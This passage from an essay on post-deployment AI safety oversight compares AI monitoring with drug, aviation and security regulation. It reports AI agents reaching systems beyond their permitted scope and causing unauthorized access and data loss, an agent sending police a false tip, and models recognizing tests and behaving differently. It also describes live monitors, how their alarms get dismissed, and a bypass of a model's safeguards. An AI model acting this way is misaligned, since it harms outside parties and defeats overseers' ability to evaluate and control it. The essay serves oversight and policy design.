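- If the agent tries to reach a system outside its permitted scope, the scaffold ends the run and alerts a person.
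- After one confirmed case of unauthorized access or serious data loss, the developer switches off that combination for everyone.
- If a sequential test shows that less serious failures have risen above the agreed rate, the developer stops expanding the release.

An unconfirmed alarm should trigger only the rule that ends a single run. A false alarm then ends only one run, and people may be too slow to stop the agent themselves, a concern that Rao and colleagues also raise about live monitoring in general. In the example with two checks, pausing the whole product after every alarm would mean 181 pauses, 100 of them caused by false alarms. With a good configuration log, the developer can often pause only the browser, or only the combination of the browser and shared memory.

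The rules should also state what must happen before a restart. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and many of its riskier training environments. It restarted the tests after adding the live monitor and other protections. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments stayed paused until someone could review them by hand.

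Reviewers also need rules for dismissing alarms. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use longer. The same could easily happen with a deployed monitor if 99% of its alarms are false. Requiring a written reason for each dismissal and having a second person recheck a random sample of dismissals would show how often reviewers are wrong.

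There should be a separate deadline for telling the people affected. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for investigating and publishing cases of misalignment. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they need a closer look. Complicated cases, especially those involving outside organizations, follow a slower track. The Medicare breach was one of these, and the delay left a government unaware of a flaw in its own system.

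OpenAI notified the Australian government 29 days after documenting the breach and attributed the delay to validating and investigating the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent the notice to an inbox for security tips from the public. Information Age reports that staff first saw the notice almost 36 hours later and that it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A developer whose agents use outside systems could avoid much of that delay by sending a short warning as soon as it confirms unauthorized access, calling the affected organization's security team directly, and supplying the full analysis later.

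## Where does the comparison with drug safety break down?

Reporting ratios, self-controlled comparisons and several other methods described so far come from drug safety, and they rely on assumptions that are only partly true of AI. A tablet on sale today is usually the same as one sold ten years ago, while models and scaffolds change within weeks. One patient's bad reaction rarely makes the next patient's more likely, but thousands of copies of an AI system can fail at once. In other ways AI is easier to study, because a developer can rerun a failure a hundred times and withdraw a product within hours.

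### The case for the comparison

Peter Embí, a medical informatics researcher, proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" in 2021. In slides for a US health technology committee, Embí (2024) defines it as the methods for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the harmful effects of algorithms in health care. Embí told the Regenstrief Institute that an algorithm's performance changes with the data, the setting and the way people use it, so a helpful tool can become harmful after deployment.

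Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, turned the idea into five practices.

| Practice | With drugs | Proposed for medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation after approval | Studies of larger and more varied groups of patients, with periodic safety reports | Tests on data from other hospitals and later dates, and studies of how staff use the system |
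| Case reports | Patients, doctors and manufacturers report suspected reactions | Anyone in contact with the system reports errors, with its version and the events that led up to them |
| Standard data | A shared dictionary of medical terms | Shared terms for data, models and tests |
| Finding the cause | Stop the drug, or give it again | Reproduce the error, then remove parts of the system |
| Informing users | A leaflet lists known harms by seriousness and frequency | A similar document for each AI system |

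Proponents of the comparison argue that drug safety methods can be applied to AI even though AI is poorly understood. Scientists still don't know exactly how some widely prescribed drugs work, and have been wrong about others. Drug safety researchers developed ways to find harms without first understanding the mechanism, and AI developers need to be able to do the same.

This is a proposal, though, not a test of whether the practices work. Clinical Leader (2026) notes that many organizations still lack a practical way to apply such ideas. Medical AI is also the easiest case for the comparison because, according to Balendran and colleagues, regulators mostly approve "locked" systems, which don't change after approval. A coding assistant that gets new tools every month is much less like a drug.

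### Evidence expires

A drug regulator can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note that pooling is much harder with AI, because companies throughout the supply chain can retrain a model or put it in a different scaffold, and either can change the risk. Data pooled across those versions may describe several different products.

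Frequent updates most weaken methods that gather evidence slowly, such as incident reports and long sequential tests. Suppose a configuration fails once in 100,000 runs, is run 1,000 times a day, and is updated after four weeks. The chance of at least one failure in those 28,000 runs is 24%. The chance of three, the minimum for an alert from a reporting ratio, is about 0.3%. A drug with the same rate of harm would stay on sale for years while reports accumulated.

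The developer could combine data from several versions, but only by assuming that the updates didn't change the failure rate, which is what it wants to find out. A configuration with a million runs a day would have about 280 failures in the same four weeks, so it doesn't have this problem. The expiry of data matters most for unusual combinations of tools and settings, which testers are also least likely to have tried.

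### Copies can fail together

Most of the statistical methods borrowed from medicine assume that one person's reaction is independent of another's. This is usually true, with exceptions such as a contaminated batch. But copies of a model share the same weights, and often the same instructions and tools, so a single change to any of these can affect every copy that shares it.

Suppose an assistant handles a million runs a day and one run in 10,000 fails on average. If the failures are independent, about 100 occur every day and the developer soon notices. But the same average could come from a shared fault that makes every run fail on one day in 10,000. A month of monitoring would have a 99.7% chance of missing this fault. Applying the rule of three to those 30 million clean runs would put the upper limit on the failure rate at one in ten million, a thousand times lower than the true average.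 The developer has only 30 independent observations, one for each day, and by the same rule these can't rule out a day of total failure as often as every ten days.

Shared faults also weaken staged releases, because a small first stage may end before the fault occurs. Adding more users to that stage wouldn't help much. It is better to cause the fault in a test environment, for example by switching off a service that every copy relies on.

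### Predicting and naming harms

Once researchers knew which enzyme breaks down terfenadine, they could predict that taking it with other drugs that block the enzyme would be dangerous. Such knowledge reduces the amount of testing needed. A thousand drugs form almost 500,000 pairs, but checking each drug against ten enzymes takes only 10,000 experiments.

AI has no comparable theory of how components interact. An engineer can't test a browser and a memory separately and then look up what they will do together. Testers therefore have little basis for skipping combinations, which makes the search before release harder. Incident reports are also harder to interpret, because an analyst who suspects a pair of components usually can't check whether a known mechanism would explain the incident.

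Permissions are a partial substitute. An assistant that can't write or delete files can't destroy them, so testers can skip combinations without those permissions when testing for that failure. But permissions show only which failures are possible, not how often they will happen.

Drug regulators also have a good idea of which harms to look for. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, which researchers have studied extensively because so many drugs pass through the liver. Some of the important harms from AI may never have happened before. Testers tend to study scenarios they can already imagine, as US financial regulators did before 2008, when their stress tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

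Even familiar harms from AI lack standard names. In drug safety, regulators and companies share a common vocabulary, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). Without a similar vocabulary for AI, six reports of lost work might be recorded as two "deleted folders", two "overwritten files" and two "failed saves", and no group would reach the minimum of three reports for an alert. Companies could remove this difference by agreeing on a list of terms, though Carpenter and Ezell expect standardization to take considerable time and investment.

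### Tests, attackers and bystanders

A model may recognize that it is being tested and change its behavior, whereas a drug has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy. Some models recognized the test when OpenAI replayed coding tasks. Patients and doctors may also behave differently when they know they are in a study, but researchers can hide from them who got the drug. Test recognition weakens every kind of testing before release and can distort comparisons between configurations. If a model recognizes tests of the bare version more easily than tests of the full agent, it may behave better in the bare version, making the scaffold look more harmful than it is.

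Few patients try to trigger a drug's side effects, but some users look for ways to make a model fail. Anthropic says that it, the US and British governments and outside groups spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which launched on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government restricted the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of its cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). After such a discovery, the failure rate depends partly on how many people know the method and want to use it, which developers can't predict by replaying last month's conversations.

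Doctors have to think of new uses for a drug, but an agent can find an unexpected use for a tool by itself, as GPT-5.1 did when it used its browser as a calculator. A covering array can include every pair of settings and still miss a failure like this if no test task prompts it.

An agent can harm people who have never used it, whereas drugs mainly harm the people who take them (antibiotics that encourage resistant bacteria are one exception). The Philadelphia police didn't know that Claude had sent them a false tip, so they couldn't have reported it. Incident reports will miss many such cases, and so will a randomized trial that measures only what happens to users. Developers therefore need to check what their agents do to outside systems as well as whether their users are satisfied.

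### Where AI is easier to study

Drug regulators often have to compare reports with each other because they don't know how many people took a drug. An AI developer can record every step of every run and count exactly how many runs each configuration had. But Balendran and colleagues warn that logs may still leave out the circumstances around an error. A hospital's log might show what the AI recommended but not that a nurse had entered another patient's results.

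Finding the cause of a failure is also much easier with AI systems than with drugs. Doctors sometimes give a patient a suspected drug again to see whether the reaction returns, which is called rechallenge. This can be dangerous, and a single result may not be conclusive. Assessors then rate the drug's link to the reaction as, for example, "certain", "probable" or "possible". An AI developer can safely use ablation, rerunning the failing case 100 times with a suspected component and 100 times without it. If the case fails about half the time, 100 runs measure the rate to within about 10 percentage points. Ablation works only if the developer has kept the old model version and can recreate the files and web pages the agent saw.

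An AI model can also be withdrawn very quickly. Terfenadine's makers stopped distributing it about a year after the FDA proposed withdrawing its approval. By contrast, the government's order to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said complying meant disabling Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all customers.

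Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic left the model unchanged and added a classifier that detects the reported method and sends those requests to an older model. Anthropic says this blocks the method in more than 99% of test cases. A drug maker can't repair a drug by adding a filter like this. But adding the classifier also created a new configuration, so some of the earlier test results no longer applied.

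Most of these advantages disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights. People can then run copies on their own computers, where the developer has no logs, doesn't know how many runs there are and can't switch anything off. Patients also kept leftover terfenadine, but those pills eventually ran out. But published weights also let researchers keep testing exactly the same model for years.

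### Who must report, who has the data and who can order a withdrawal

The table compares the main arrangements in the United States. The entries for drugs and cars come mostly from Gailmard and colleagues.

| | Who must report | Who has the data | Who can order a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Manufacturers; patients and doctors may also report | FDA, which makes its reports public | FDA |
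| Cars | Manufacturers | The road safety agency, NHTSA, which makes its reports public | NHTSA |
| General-purpose AI models | Large developers, for a few very severe incidents under state laws | Mostly the developers | No dedicated agency; the government used export controls in the Fable case |

The FDA and NHTSA can already act against unsafe AI in a medical device or a car. The regulatory gap is in general-purpose models and the agents companies build from them.

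Congress gave the FDA many of its powers after disasters. In 1937, more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine its maker had sold without safety testing. A law passed the next year required companies to show a drug was safe before selling it, and amendments in 1962 required them to report harmful reactions.

A regulator's legal powers don't guarantee that companies will produce the evidence it needs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that FDA approved in 2008, for which companies had promised 85 follow-up studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of these commitments and submitted another 8 studies for review. An AI regulator would also need many more staff than the US government has assigned so far. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and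 Innovation, had a budget of $10 million in 2024. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the center tests models under voluntary agreements, while drug companies have to run trials.

Several proposals would give the government more power over AI companies. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). It would also require incident reports and outside audits. In September the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate negotiators were drafting another bill that would let the government block unsafe releases and let companies challenge those decisions in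 court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

### Should AI models need approval, as drugs do?

Under what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, a company has to test its product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company can sell it. They argue that this works for drugs because the product is a clearly defined molecule, the regulator knows which companies are developing drugs and can see their trials, the likely harms are familiar enough for researchers to estimate their probabilities, and it is hard to sell a new drug in secret.

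Each condition is weaker for AI. Carpenter and Ezell consider the most serious obstacles to be the difficulty of enforcing rules on testing and release and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They don't conclude that approval is impossible. US drug law began in 1906 without any power to block most new medicines, and developed over decades along with the science of clinical trials. They acknowledge that learning gradually is a poor plan if society can't easily recover from the first severe failure.

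Supporters see the lack of good tests as a reason to require approval. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency made companies produce the evidence. A company that can't sell its product without approval also has a stronger reason to comply than one that can budget for fines. *Certified Safe* (2024) also urges governments to consider approval seriously, but says they should take several preparatory steps first.

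Some AI companies now support similar rules. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, and wants a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block or reverse a release. A policy framework by Anthropic (2026) suggests letting an agency restrict a model if an evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophe, with courts to check the agency's power. OpenAI's proposal in June would not have let its evaluator block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules that included evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026).

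*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a general-purpose model could do more harm than delaying a drug, because it could slow progress across the whole economy. It also argues that large companies can afford lawyers and withstand the wait, while startups and universities can't. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, also opposes drug-style approval, but considers the process that removed Fable 5 even worse in some ways. The FDA has to follow an established procedure and give technical reasons, whereas the government never published a standard that Fable 5 had failed.

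Both sides mostly discuss approving models, which would miss many failures that appear only when a model is combined with tools or scaffolds. Anthropic's framework covers only very large developers and four kinds of catastrophic risk. If a small company bought access to an approved model, added shared memory and permission to delete files, and the system then wrongly deleted some, the framework would cover neither the company nor the loss. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators may want to approve what such companies do as well, but note that these companies often lack the expertise and model access needed for thorough testing.

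A regulator could approve a model for a stated range of tools and permissions, much as a drug label warns against certain combinations, and require new tests for anything outside that range. This would help with severe failures that testers can describe in advance, but less with combinations that nobody has thought of. A review lasting months would also be too slow for a product that changes every few weeks.

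### Aviation, software and computer security

Other fields have more experience with some of the problems that medicine rarely faces.

| Problem | Field with more experience | Practice to borrow |
|---|---|---|
| The product changes every few weeks | Software engineering | Save every test that has revealed a failure, and rerun them all on each new version |
| One fault can affect every copy | Aviation | Ground every aircraft of the same design until engineers understand the fault |
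| Near misses go unreported | Aviation | Have a separate body collect the reports, and protect the people who send them |
| People look for weaknesses on purpose | Computer security | Let researchers report flaws privately, then warn everyone affected |

Rerunning old tests is the best way to deal with outdated evidence. A clean result from last month is weak evidence about this month's configuration, but the same test can be just as useful as before.

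In aviation, pilots can help others learn from near misses by reporting them to a system run by NASA rather than by the FAA, which regulates pilots. A similar system for AI might collect reports from engineers whose agent tried to delete a database but lacked permission. Most reporting laws don't count such events as serious incidents, but the reports may show that a failure needs only one more component.

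Computer security is the closest match for failures that affect outsiders. After a self-spreading program disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, the US government helped set up a center at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses. More recently, according to Gailmard and colleagues, a US government pilot program warned over 7,600 organizations about weaknesses in their systems, and these warnings led to fixes for more than 3 million weaknesses. A similar service could have passed OpenAI's warning to the right people in the Australian government much sooner.

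These fields have limits as guides too. Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, and engineers understand the physics of the parts. One clean rerun can be good evidence that a conventional software fault is fixed, but not that an agent's occasional failure is fixed. Medicine is the better guide here because its researchers have had to compare groups to find out whether a treatment changed anything.
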